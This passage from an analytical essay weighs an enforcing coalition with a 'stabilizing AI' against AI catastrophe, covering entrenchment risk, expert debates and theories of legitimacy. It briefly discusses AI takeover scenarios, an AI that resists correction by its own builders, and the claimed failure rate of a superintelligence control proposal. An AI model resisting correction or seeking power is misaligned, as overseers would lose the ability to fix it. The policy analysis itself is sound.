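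A stabilizing AI could come close to this without anyone intending it. Its builders would want it to resist tampering, because a thief or a rogue member could otherwise turn it against the rest. But this resistance would also hinder honest correction. Suppose the founders tell the AI to stop any training run above a certain size, and twenty years later researchers learn how to do much larger runs safely. If the AI treats every attempt to raise the limit as an attack, the limit will stay. Reloading the original AI would not help, because that reveals only departures from the founders' instructions, not mistakes in them.

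All this depends on giving an AI a precise goal and confirming that the AI keeps it, which nobody can yet do reliably. Keeping leaders in power through surveillance and loyal security forces requires much less technical ability. For now, a coalition is more likely to leave people stuck with its leaders than with an unchangeable constitution, though leaders who stay long enough might acquire the means to make a constitution unchangeable.

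### An emergency with no obvious end

The coalition would also have a reason to stay in place that many decent people would accept. Wars and epidemics usually end visibly, but the danger of catastrophic AI doesn't, because people still know how to build it or could rediscover how. Bostrom points out that the world remains vulnerable permanently if the dangerous knowledge survives and nobody ever finds a protective technology.

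Years without an incident could mean that the threat has passed or that enforcement is working, and the officials with access to the secret evidence would have jobs that depend on the answer. They might be right to say that stopping would be reckless, but they could repeat that claim indefinitely and nobody outside could check it.

The coalition also cannot always publish its evidence, since a detailed explanation of why some research is dangerous might teach people how to do it. Bostrom mentions a precedent from the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment, because a few experts could put subjects beyond public discussion. If the coalition's powers expired on a fixed date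 unless renewed, people would at least have to debate renewing them, but those making the decision would need to see the evidence too.

### What Bostrom left undecided

Bostrom doesn't judge whether stronger policing and global governance would be good on balance, though critics sometimes treat him as an advocate of worldwide surveillance. The vulnerable world hypothesis is one reason in favour of both, and he thinks the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He writes that he says little about the downsides because people already know them well, and that readers should not conclude that the arguments against are weak. Besides the dangers of despotism and capture, he mentions that people might see a world government as less legitimate than their own state, and that it might grow sluggish or drift away from the public interest. He also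 lists benefits, including fewer wars, less crime and milder punishments.

Bostrom gives two arguments for accepting the risk of totalitarianism. The protection might be worth the risk, or a well-meaning project begun in a calm period might make totalitarianism less likely overall by preventing a cruder project begun in a crisis. The second argument deserves to be taken seriously. Bostrom expects that if people could easily make nuclear weapons and had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Rules people wrote beforehand would almost certainly be better than that. But careful people must still control the project when the crisis comes, and Sanchez's cameras illustrate how that could go wrong.

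### Doubts about the danger

Opponents of enforcement say that the danger is overstated, that enforcement would do more harm than the danger itself, or that enforcement would spread beyond its target. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and a good reply to one may not answer the rest.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable. Many people in the technology industry believed that guns, germs and computer hacking were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson had not seen a data series that showed it. He later added a comment from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the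 heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against changing the law to suit an extreme case, and planning for unlikely disasters may go wrong in the same way. People can imagine disasters that more government would cause as well as ones it would prevent, and weighing them against each other is very hard. Hanson wanted people to look for new dangers in governance as energetically as Bostrom had looked for new benefits. He did not oppose governance itself, and thought that improving it might be the priority.

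This is a fair objection to the claim that the world has already become more vulnerable. It is weaker against Bostrom, who leaves open whether his hypothesis is true. We cannot learn much from past weapons about a technology with no close precedent, and the actor that builds a catastrophic AI may be a company with billions of dollars rather than a lone fanatic. Cost is also less reassuring when the weapon is a computer file, because someone who steals an advanced model avoids almost all of the high cost of training it.

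Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts the danger for other reasons. In November 2025 he debated Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The institute had called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In the transcript, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball puts the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. Tegmark puts the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if AI continues to have no regulation like that for medicines.

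Ball does expect AI to become very powerful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours the following month, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at more than 80 per cent. But he thought such a system was unlikely to become an enemy of humanity. He argued that an AI that wanted power would probably do better by creating wealth than by starting a war, much as companies have been more successful modern conquerors than countries. He also expected an overnight takeover to be impossible because physical equipment is replaced slowly.

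In Shapira's debate, the two men also disagreed about whether AI's self-improvement could get out of control. Ball pointed out that people have always used technologies to improve those same technologies, as when they used iron to make better iron, and that none of these loops has got out of control. Tegmark replied that humans had always been part of these loops and had slowed them down. Earlier in the debate, Ball had said that he doubted any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide would not have sold it if they had known that it caused severe birth defects. This is a strong reply because a company can hold back a dangerous model only if it recognises the danger.

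Tegmark cited a calculation he had made with three MIT students, in which a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence failed 92 per cent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. His own figure is hard to defend as a measurement, because it depends heavily on assumptions about systems that nobody has built. But nobody has good evidence for 0.01 per cent either, and the case for enforcement holds even if the risk is somewhere between the two.

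### Whether the cure is worse

Someone can accept that the danger is real and still expect enforcement to add more risk than it removes. Governments have committed many of history's worst mass killings against people they ruled, and the victims of a global enforcer would have nowhere to flee. An enforcer would also want dangerous technology for itself, because it has to stay stronger than anyone it might need to stop. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rearm. The enforcer might even suppress harmless inventions that could make someone else powerful.

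Enthusiasts for technological progress often prefer defences to enforced limits. Cheap vaccines could protect people from engineered viruses without anyone watching every laboratory. However, vaccines would have to reach billions of people in time to counter a single release of a virus. It is also unclear what could protect people from a superintelligence with the wrong aims.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that oppressive enforcement could create some of the people it is meant to stop. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to destroy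 civilization. Surveillance and policing that moved towards totalitarianism would therefore enlarge this group, which would seem to justify still more surveillance.

A novel is not evidence of how often this happens. The effect on the danger might also be small. By the arithmetic Bostrom applied to halving the residual, doubling it would cause catastrophe in only about 7.5 per cent more cases. The political effect could be larger, since every plot the coalition uncovered would be an argument for extending its powers. Ćirković accepts that an unlucky world might need drastic enforcement, such as something like universal surveillance, but he would first try to map which future technologies are dangerous and to draw radicalized people back.

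Ball's main fear is tyranny. In Shapira's debate, he says researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe just by thinking about it, and have to build at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he argues, only a specially approved group could do this, and it would end up with a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". Ball describes a society in which a few people without proper democratic legitimacy run the state because they control a tool of violence. Below them is a middle class that lives off legal privileges, and below that a large underclass with little practical control over its own life. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make this outcome much more likely.

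The monopoly is a serious problem for any plan that lets a coalition keep an AI forbidden to everyone else. The claim that ordinary licensing would lead to a ruling class is less convincing, since governments already license doctors, airlines and nuclear reactors without producing one. Both men had commitments in this debate. Tegmark's institute was campaigning for the ban. Ball later joined OpenAI, which a ban would restrict (Graves and Bodach, 2026, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*), but he had made his argument months earlier.

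Ball had already criticised the institute's statement when it appeared in October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read him as offering only two options: build superintelligence about as soon as possible, or create a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Mowshowitz rejected that choice. Others he cites pointed out that countries ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and asked why even Ball's version of a ban would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark's preferred model is a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would make companies prove their products safe. That might well work inside one country, but such a regulator relies on courts and police, which are no use against another state determined to build superintelligence.

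### The reply from MIRI, and the risk of doing nothing

In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, MIRI argues that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that one more ban would add very little to their power. Nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and MIRI sees no reason why a treaty on AI would. Inspectors would not have to intrude much on ordinary people, because the most advanced AI still needs huge numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. MIRI concedes that people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. It therefore wants governments to stop the research now, while a ban can still be unobtrusive.

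This is a good answer to the claim that any ban leads to dictatorship, but it doesn't apply to a stabilizing AI. MIRI's ban would bind governments as well as companies, so no one would have the forbidden technology. A coalition that used its own powerful AI to enforce a ban would have the technology it denied to everyone else.

Nuclear weapons give some idea of how long such exceptions can last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five states with nuclear weapons and commits them to pursue disarmament. More than fifty years later, all five still have their weapons. This is a limited kind of entrenchment, since none of the five has been able to rule the world with its bombs, partly because the others have bombs too. A coalition that held the only powerful AI would have no such rivals.

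Yet letting everyone race to build advanced AI could also end in dictatorship. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could stop everyone else without a mandate or any promise to give up that power. Tegmark told Ball that people such as Bernie Sanders feared a tiny clique in San Francisco gaining more power than anyone in history. Ball agreed that "all manner of tyranny is possible with AI", and expects AI to challenge the nation-state whatever governments do. An enforcing coalition should therefore be judged on how much entrenchment risk it adds to what already exists, and it might conceivably reduce the total.

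### Enforcement that spreads

A coalition could also come to control far more than dangerous AI without breaking the law. In Shapira's debate, Ball imagines two ways of approving a new model. In the first, the nine Supreme Court justices vote on whether the model is likely to take over the world. Ball would not worry much about the results, and expects that a useful model that displaced some workers would pass easily. In the second, a panel that includes union representatives asks whether the model might be harmful more generally, and it might well block the same model to protect jobs. Ball thinks democratic politics would push a regulator towards these wider questions, because AI threatens so many established interests and they would use the regulator to defend themselves.

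Tegmark largely agreed that people wanted a ban for different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces, worried about national security, others about jobs, and religious leaders about human dignity. Tegmark proposed starting with one narrow requirement, that companies make a quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the government. This would help at first, but once the regulator existed, a supporter who had joined the campaign to protect jobs would have good reason to ask for a second requirement.

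Ball uses the FDA to show that rules can also outlive the assumptions behind them. In his account, its system of testing drugs for their average effect on large groups reflects an old belief that a disease works much the same way in everyone. Scientists now know that one person's cancer can differ greatly from another's, but the system is hard to change, and many people depend on it, including those who run the trials. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told 80,000 Hours. This would be small-scale lock-in without a tyrant. But when Tegmark asked whether the FDA should close, Ball said that it needed profound reform and that someone had to test drugs before people took them.

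Governments might expand surveillance to save money. Bostrom suggests that monitoring everyone could pay for itself through ordinary law enforcement, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce the cost of police, courts and prisons. His argument about vulnerability supports only the power to suppress acts that an overwhelming majority strongly opposes, but the cameras would record everything else too. Governments disagree deeply about what should be a crime, and some would use the recordings to find people planning a peaceful protest.

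Not every enforcer expands like this. The inspectors who police the ban on chemical weapons have not become a world police force, but they have a narrow subject and cannot compel a powerful state. An AI that can search the world's communications or disable its computers would give officials many more opportunities to take on new tasks.

### Weighing one risk against the other

If the costs and benefits were this simple, a coalition could decide whether to act with one comparison. It should enforce if

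fall in catastrophe risk > added entrenchment risk × relative badness of entrenchment.

Relative badness is how bad permanent entrenchment would be compared with the catastrophe, which counts as 1. In these invented examples, enforcement would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, a fall of 12 percentage points. If it would also add 10 points to the risk of entrenchment, and entrenchment is half as bad as the catastrophe, the expected harm from entrenchment rises by 10 × 0.5 = 5. That is less than 12, so the coalition should enforce. If enforcement would instead add 15 points, and entrenchment is just as bad as the catastrophe, the expected harm rises by 15 × 1 = 15, which exceeds 12, so the coalition should not enforce. If the added risk stays at 15 points, the coalition should enforce only when relative badness is below 0.8.

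Relative badness depends partly on what the catastrophe is. If it is human extinction, a value of 1 means life under the coalition would be no better than having no people. Many people would choose a lower number, since even a harsh regime leaves survivors who might eventually be free. Bostrom's definition of devastation is much broader and includes the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. Humanity could recover from that, so a permanent tyranny might be several times worse.

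MacAskill offers a stranger reason to use a higher number even for extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. He also thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. If these civilizations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth, say, 75 per cent less than it seems. Entrenchment would then be four times as bad by comparison. In the first example, its relative badness would rise from 0.5 to 2 and the harm from enforcement from 5 to 20, which would reverse the decision. This argument would persuade only someone who cares mainly about the very distant future, because the people alive now would still die.

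A coalition also has more than two options. Suppose a disabler that can attack any computer achieves the 12-point fall and adds 10 points of entrenchment risk, while a blocker that works only on registered chips achieves a 9-point fall and adds 3. If entrenchment is half as bad as the catastrophe, the disabler's net benefit is 7 points and the blocker's is 7.5. If entrenchment is equally bad, the net benefits are 2 and 6. The less effective tool can therefore be the better choice, and its advantage grows the worse people judge entrenchment to be.

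The comparison cannot settle the dispute between Ball and Tegmark, but it shows how much depends on the probability of catastrophe. If the whole risk is 0.01 per cent, as Ball thinks, then even perfect enforcement reduces it by only 0.01 percentage points, and almost any added risk of tyranny outweighs that benefit. If the risk is 90 per cent, enforcement that halved it would reduce it by 45 points, three times the added risk of tyranny in the pessimistic example. A coalition's own members would probably choose between such estimates, and being in charge would give them a motive to believe a high figure for catastrophe and a low one for entrenchment.

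## What would make an enforcing coalition legitimate

A person can agree that someone must stop dangerous AI projects and still deny that a particular coalition has the right to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the philosopher John Simmons makes a similar distinction about governments. He argues that even if there is a good moral case for having states, that does not give any actual state the right to rule the people it governs.

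An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make and enforce rules, and in the descriptive sense if people widely believe that it has this right. A coalition that attacked the wrong building and covered up the mistake might keep the public's trust without deserving it, while a scrupulous coalition might lose it because of a rival's propaganda.

The sociologist Max Weber, who used "legitimacy" in the descriptive sense, thought that people accept a political order because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. A new coalition would have no tradition behind it and would depend mostly on legality. Belief matters because a government that accepts the coalition's right to set limits has less reason to hide a data centre from it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) adds that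 support based on moral reasons may last longer than support based on fear or self-interest, since interests change and threats are not always believable.

Buchanan and Keohane also argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just, because people disagree too much about justice to make it a requirement for legitimacy, and because progress towards justice depends on working institutions. If they are right, a flawed coalition could still be legitimate, and its critics should try to reform it instead of sabotaging it.

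Philosophers also disagree about what legitimacy justifies. For John Rawls it mainly justifies coercion, and for Joseph Raz it mainly justifies authority, which creates a duty to obey. Coercion can be justified without authority. For example, a bystander may take the car keys from a drunk driver without a general right to give that driver orders. In the same way, a coalition might be permitted to stop a dangerous project even if other states had no duty to follow its rules.

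### A data centre in a state that never agreed

Suppose a coalition of democracies has published a limit on the size of AI training runs. A company begins a much larger run at a data centre in a state that never joined the coalition or accepted the limit. The coalition asks the state's government to stop the run, but the government refuses because its own scientists consider it safe. The coalition's stabilizing AI then breaks into the data centre's computers and disables them, which ends the run and injures nobody.

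Whether the coalition had the right to enforce limits depends on which standard it has to meet: the consent of those it binds, good results, accountable procedure, or freedom from domination.

### Consent

John Locke wrote in 1690 that nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent. If the same is true of states, the attack was illegitimate. Locke allowed for tacit consent, but the coalition cannot claim it because this government openly refused.

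Requiring every state's consent gives every government a veto, when one reckless project might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Buchanan and Keohane reject the requirement for a more general reason. Many governments violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on to anyone else. The requirement might protect weak states from strong ones, but it would also let tyrannies block any institution they disliked.

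They give much more weight to democracies that respect their citizens' rights. In their view, we should presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless such states continue to consent to it. But this presumption can be overridden. For example, a democracy fighting an unjust war could not make an institution illegitimate by objecting to its attempts to stop the war. The case would be similar if a democracy objected to attempts to stop a training run that seriously endangered other countries.

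So if the state with the data centre is a democracy, the coalition must overcome a strong presumption against overriding its refusal. A dictatorship's refusal counts for less, although its people have not agreed to anything either.

Consent has to be substantially voluntary, so a state's signature is not always enough. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a poor country's membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) meets this standard, because staying out would do the country so much harm. Some plans for AI would put states under similar pressure. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only states that comply with international safeguards should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A state that refused would therefore have almost nowhere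 else to buy the chips, and it might sign only because it needed them.

Thomas Hobbes held that people who promise to obey a threatening power create a sovereign just as legitimate as one they set up by agreement. On that view, a coalition could become legitimate by frightening people into promising obedience, so requiring legitimacy would no longer protect anyone.

### Good results

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. He answers that a legitimate authority serves the people it directs. According to his "normal justification thesis", we normally establish someone's authority over others by showing that those people would act better on the reasons they already have if they followed the authority's directives instead of their own judgement.

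Every government already has a strong reason to stop companies on its territory from causing a catastrophe. If a government would do this more reliably by following the coalition's limit, the coalition has authority over training runs on that government's territory, even if the government never agreed.

Raz also thinks that a legitimate order should replace some of the subject's own reasons, instead of being weighed alongside them. Suppose the state's regulators correctly judge 90 of every 100 proposed runs and the coalition correctly judges 98. If all mistakes are equally bad and the state cannot tell which two runs the coalition has misjudged, it does better to follow the coalition every time than to follow its own regulators. It should therefore have stopped this run itself, even though its scientists disagreed.

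One attraction of this standard is that it limits the coalition's authority to matters on which the coalition is the better judge, so its knowledge of AI gives it no right to dictate a country's taxes or trade policy.

However, the coalition itself would probably supply the figure of 98. Its mistakes might also be biased, if it tended to judge projects dangerous when they competed with its members' companies. A government that could not examine the evidence could not tell whether the coalition was a better judge or a self-interested one.

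The standard also leaves out democracy. An unelected committee of experts could satisfy Raz's thesis if its judgement were good enough. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the thesis fails to capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate. People often want a say in a decision even when someone else would decide it better.

### Accountable procedure

Buchanan and Keohane's own standard combines results with procedure. They start with three criteria:

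- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery.
- **Comparative benefit:** it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better.
- **Integrity:** there must be no egregious gap between what it does and the procedures and goals it professes.

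The attack on the data centre injured nobody, so it may well pass the first criterion, but it would be harder to defend if the same computers had been running a hospital. It fails the second if inspectors could have ended the run by negotiation. Whether it passes the third depends on how the coalition treats its allies. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. A coalition that disabled an outsider's data centre but overlooked a member's equally large run would have the same fault.

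Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might fail one or two of the criteria and still be legitimate if there were no acceptable alternative and the institution had the means and the will to correct the failure. An enforcing coalition would be tempted to invoke this exception, because it could always describe the alternative as extinction.

Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether an institution meets the criteria, so Buchanan and Keohane add requirements about information and accountability. Accountability requires standards for judging officials, information about what they did, and the power to penalize them for failing. Officials must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. A coalition could likewise be fully accountable to its members' parliaments without being accountable at all to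 the state it attacked.

They therefore want institutions to justify controversial decisions in public and to let outsiders dispute the terms of accountability, including who gets to judge. If an institution persistently refuses to give outsiders the information they need, the outsiders should presume it is illegitimate. By this standard, the coalition should have shown the other government its evidence and heard the reply before attacking, if there was time. Sharing the evidence would be difficult if it might teach someone how to build a dangerous system.

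Buchanan and Keohane designed this standard for bodies such as the WTO, and they note that global institutions generally do not wield coercive power. An enforcing coalition would wield it, so it should have to meet a stricter standard. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2012) deals with a closer case, military action against harms that are neither happening nor imminent, and argues that preventive war can be justified only within an appropriate institution governed by rules. A training run might be months away from harming anyone, so the same argument would rule out an attack on it improvised by a few allies.

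### Freedom from domination

*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) treats freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without the other's permission or control, even if it never does. People under a benevolent colonial government are still unfree, because they depend on it staying benevolent.

An enforcing coalition could therefore dominate a country without attacking it. Pettit suggests a "straight-talk test", which peoples pass if their representatives can deal with each other frankly and none has to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant". A minister negotiating fishing rights with a coalition that could shut down the country's banks would be careful not to annoy it, even if nobody mentioned the AI. The minister would have much less to worry about if the coalition's AI could only detect large training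 runs.

Pettit argues that freedom from domination requires protecting a people only in its "sovereign liberties", the choices that every people can exercise at the same time. These exclude harming other peoples or unilaterally adding to global dangers such as climate change or antibiotic resistance. They presumably also exclude training runs that might kill people in other countries.

Pettit expects states to settle where this liberty ends through long debate and compromise. Until then, he says, international interventions should be supported by standards that states currently recognise, and states acting to relieve others should act together. The coalition acted together, but its limit was not yet a recognised standard. The attack would be much easier to justify if most of the world, including many non-members, had accepted a similar limit.

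Pettit also thinks the domination of a state is bad only because it reduces the freedom of citizens who would otherwise control that state. On his view, a dictatorship that does not represent its people has no valid claim of its own against outside domination. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges the view that only representative states have such a claim. Which view is right matters for many of the states that a coalition of democracies would leave out.

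### Where the standards disagree

The four standards give different answers once the details of the case change.

| The case | Consent | Good results | Accountable procedure | Freedom from domination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run was dangerous, and the coalition attacked in secret | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The run was harmless, but the coalition had published its rules and heard the state's objections | Fails | Fails this time, though the coalition may usually be the better judge | Passes, if the coalition admits the mistake and corrects it | Depends on whether most states recognise the limit |
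| The state had freely accepted the limit and then broke it | Passes | Depends on the danger | Depends on how the coalition reached its decision | Passes only if the coalition cannot easily use the AI for other purposes |

The first row is the most troubling, because a coalition convinced of its own good judgement is likely to end up there. If the run would have caused a catastrophe, most people would probably be glad that somebody stopped it. But a good result justifies one attack much better than it justifies a permanent power to attack.

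Unanimous consent is too strict a requirement when one refusal could be fatal. A coalition could act without it and still meet much of the other standards by getting as many states as possible to recognise the limit, giving outsiders a real chance to dispute its decisions, and choosing tools that have little use beyond enforcing the limit.

### One state, some democracies or every state

A single state could decide fastest because it would not need to persuade anyone, but it would also be judging its own evidence. *Preventive war a useful tool*, from the think tank Brookings, argues that when every country in a region agrees on preventive action, the factual claims behind it are more likely to be true. It also argues that a collective decision by elected governments would be more legitimate than a decision by any one of them. Belfield similarly thinks that an AI project run by the United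 States and its allies could be more legitimate, and less prone to misuse, than one run by a large company or a single state.

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to both alternatives. It holds this view weakly, and only as advice for a world in which the first AGI project might become a world government. Autocracy is the worst outcome to guard against in that world.

Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of the same note with fuller footnotes, illustrates the advantage of having several members. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance at any time that a democratic country's leader would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If a plot needs *n* leaders to cooperate, the chance that all of them want it is 0.2ⁿ, which falls from 20 per cent with one leader to 0.16 per cent with four.

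Forethought calls this a very simplified model, and it probably makes a coalition look safer than it would be. It assumes that leaders become authoritarian independently, but a war or an economic crisis could push several countries in the same direction at once. Also, *n* is the number of leaders a plotter needs, which may be far smaller than the number of members. If all the computers running the AI are in one country and its army can seize them, *n* is 1 and the risk is back to 20 per cent, however the members have divided their votes.

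Forethought names eight likely coalition members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. All are democracies, but Forethought picked them because each leads in AI, is a close security ally of a country that does, or provides an essential part of the chip supply chain. Democracies left out, such as France, Brazil and South Africa, could fairly ask why their voters count for less.

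Forethought's least controversial argument against including every state is that the United States would have to give up too much power. Pushing hard for global democracy might lead it to act alone, which would be worse for everyone else. Buchanan and Keohane also consider global democracy out of reach for now, because there is no worldwide political structure to support it, there is no global public used to debating common problems, and many of the member states would be undemocratic.

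But they don't conclude that democracies may decide for everyone. Elected governments answer to their own voters and tend to disregard the legitimate interests of foreigners. Democracies also tend to be richer and more powerful, so an institution that answered only to them might harm the world's poorest people.

A coalition of democracies would also leave out China, which has nuclear weapons and a leading AI industry and might see the coalition as an alliance against it. Enforcement would then require enough power to stop an unwilling great power.

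One option is for nearly every state to help set the limit while a smaller group controls the AI that enforces it. Dictatorships would then have a say in the limit without getting control of the AI. The smaller group would still pose a danger, but it would at least be enforcing a standard that other states recognised.

### Counting the people represented

Forethought's more controversial arguments are about what a wider membership would add. The first is based on the number of people represented. Replacing a single ruler with a coalition that represents a hundred million people raises that number by eight orders of magnitude. Going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion raises it by only about one more, so nearly all the gain comes from avoiding autocracy.

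The calculation is right for the eight likely members. Together they have about 750 million people, so including everyone would multiply the number of people represented by a little under eleven.

Forethought counts in orders of magnitude because it wants many moral views to be present, so that at least some of the people in charge are thoughtful and the different sides can compromise. The scale makes some sense for that purpose, because the first hundred million people bring a great range of views and the next hundred million probably repeat many of them.

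Forethought's measure makes much less sense as an answer to the people who have no vote. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million people gives about a hundred million more people a say, while going from 750 million to eight billion gives a say to more than seven billion more. If a body represented everyone in the world except the 1.4 billion people of India, leaving them out would lower its representation by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude on Forethought's measure. No Indian would accept this as a reason for having no say, because each of them would be as subject to the coalition's power as if it had left out everyone else too.

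Forethought adds that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals or digital minds, who would go unrepresented under either arrangement. This is true, but living foreigners, unlike future people, could be given a vote.

Forethought also argues that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

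These figures seem to come from a 2023 survey described in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* Pew reports a median of 31 per cent across all 24 countries, with support ranging from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. The median gives each country equal weight. Forethought probably got its much higher figure by weighting countries by population, in which case India would account for about two-fifths of the total. That would be a reasonable way to model a system of one person, one vote, but it makes the result depend heavily on India.

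The survey also found support for authoritarian government among the likely members. In the United States, 38 per cent of people under 30 supported at least one of the two authoritarian systems, as did 47 per cent of people with below-median incomes in the United Kingdom. But people can think a strong leader would be a good way to govern without wanting to abolish democracy. When Pew asked an open question about how to improve democracy, hardly anyone suggested replacing it. The idea was most common in Greece, Israel and Spain, where 1 per cent suggested it.

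So the survey gives some reason to worry about putting a powerful AI under a worldwide majority vote, but no reason to ignore what people in India or Indonesia think about a rule that would bind them.

### The complaint from outside

One person who signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence did so partly out of fear of being left out. This signatory argued that everyone would share the risks of building it, while the United States or China would get most of the benefits. Whichever country succeeded would stop others from following, by force if necessary, leaving the rest of humanity in what the signatory called a "perpetual technological cage". Such a monopoly would restrict other countries' means of invention, whereas nuclear powers restricted their means of destruction.

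The complaint assumes that developers solve alignment well enough for the owners to stay in control. It is also weaker against a coalition that gives up superintelligence itself. But a coalition that kept a powerful stabilizing AI while forbidding others to build one would be open to the complaint, however many people its members represented, because people outside the coalition might never be allowed to develop the technology.

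### What non-members are offered

Forethought wants countries outside the project to receive major benefits from AGI and credible reassurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty later. This is partly because a country that expects to end up under someone else's world government might steal the project's model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb its facilities. Forethought also thinks that many governments and people should have a stake in the project, but is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power over it.

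Benefits could include new medicines, cheap energy or access to AI services. Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would share benefits and promote research as well as monitor compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear power while checking that they do not build bombs.

A stake could also be equity, meaning part-ownership. A non-member that held shares would be entitled to a fixed part of the profits without having to ask for help each year. But it could get rich and still have no vote on what the AI does, so equity addresses the complaint about who benefits much better than the complaint about who decides.

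The promise about sovereignty is the hardest to write, because a coalition that disables forbidden data centres in other countries cannot promise never to interfere there. It could promise to interfere only with AI projects above a published limit, and only after a warning and a hearing. It would have to leave everything else alone, including taxes and elections.

Anyone outside an enforcing coalition would have reason to doubt its promises. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promises with even less risk, since nobody would be strong enough to punish it.

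Promises are therefore most believable if the coalition makes them early and gives up something it cannot easily take back. Money paid in advance, a finished power station or a vaccine factory would remain useful after a quarrel, but the coalition could quickly cut off access to an AI service. Some generous offers would also increase the coalition's power over the countries that accepted them. Pettit warns that a people who receive aid from a single benefactor may come to depend on its goodwill, as a country would if its hospitals ran on the coalition's AI.

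Non-members would be safer still if they kept some leverage, such as control of a material or machine that the coalition needed. But the most valuable sources of leverage are advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which the coalition has the strongest reason to control. Inspectors from non-member states could also help if they could see what the AI was targeting. They could warn everyone if the coalition broke its word, though they could not prevent it from doing so.

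### Who takes part now

The agreements that exist in late 2026 are far from any of this. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

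An agreement this weak needs little legitimacy because it forces nobody to do anything. If its signatories wanted to enforce a limit, they would have no claim to speak for most of the world and would lack the two countries whose cooperation matters most.

Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This approach would include the countries that the Paris Call left out, and a limit they all agreed on could become the kind of recognised standard Pettit has in mind. So far, though, it is only an appeal, and the United States has just stayed out of an agreement that would have placed almost no burden on it. That is some evidence for Forethought's view that the United States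 would not hand control of its most powerful AI to the world as a whole.

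## Acting alone or by prior agreement

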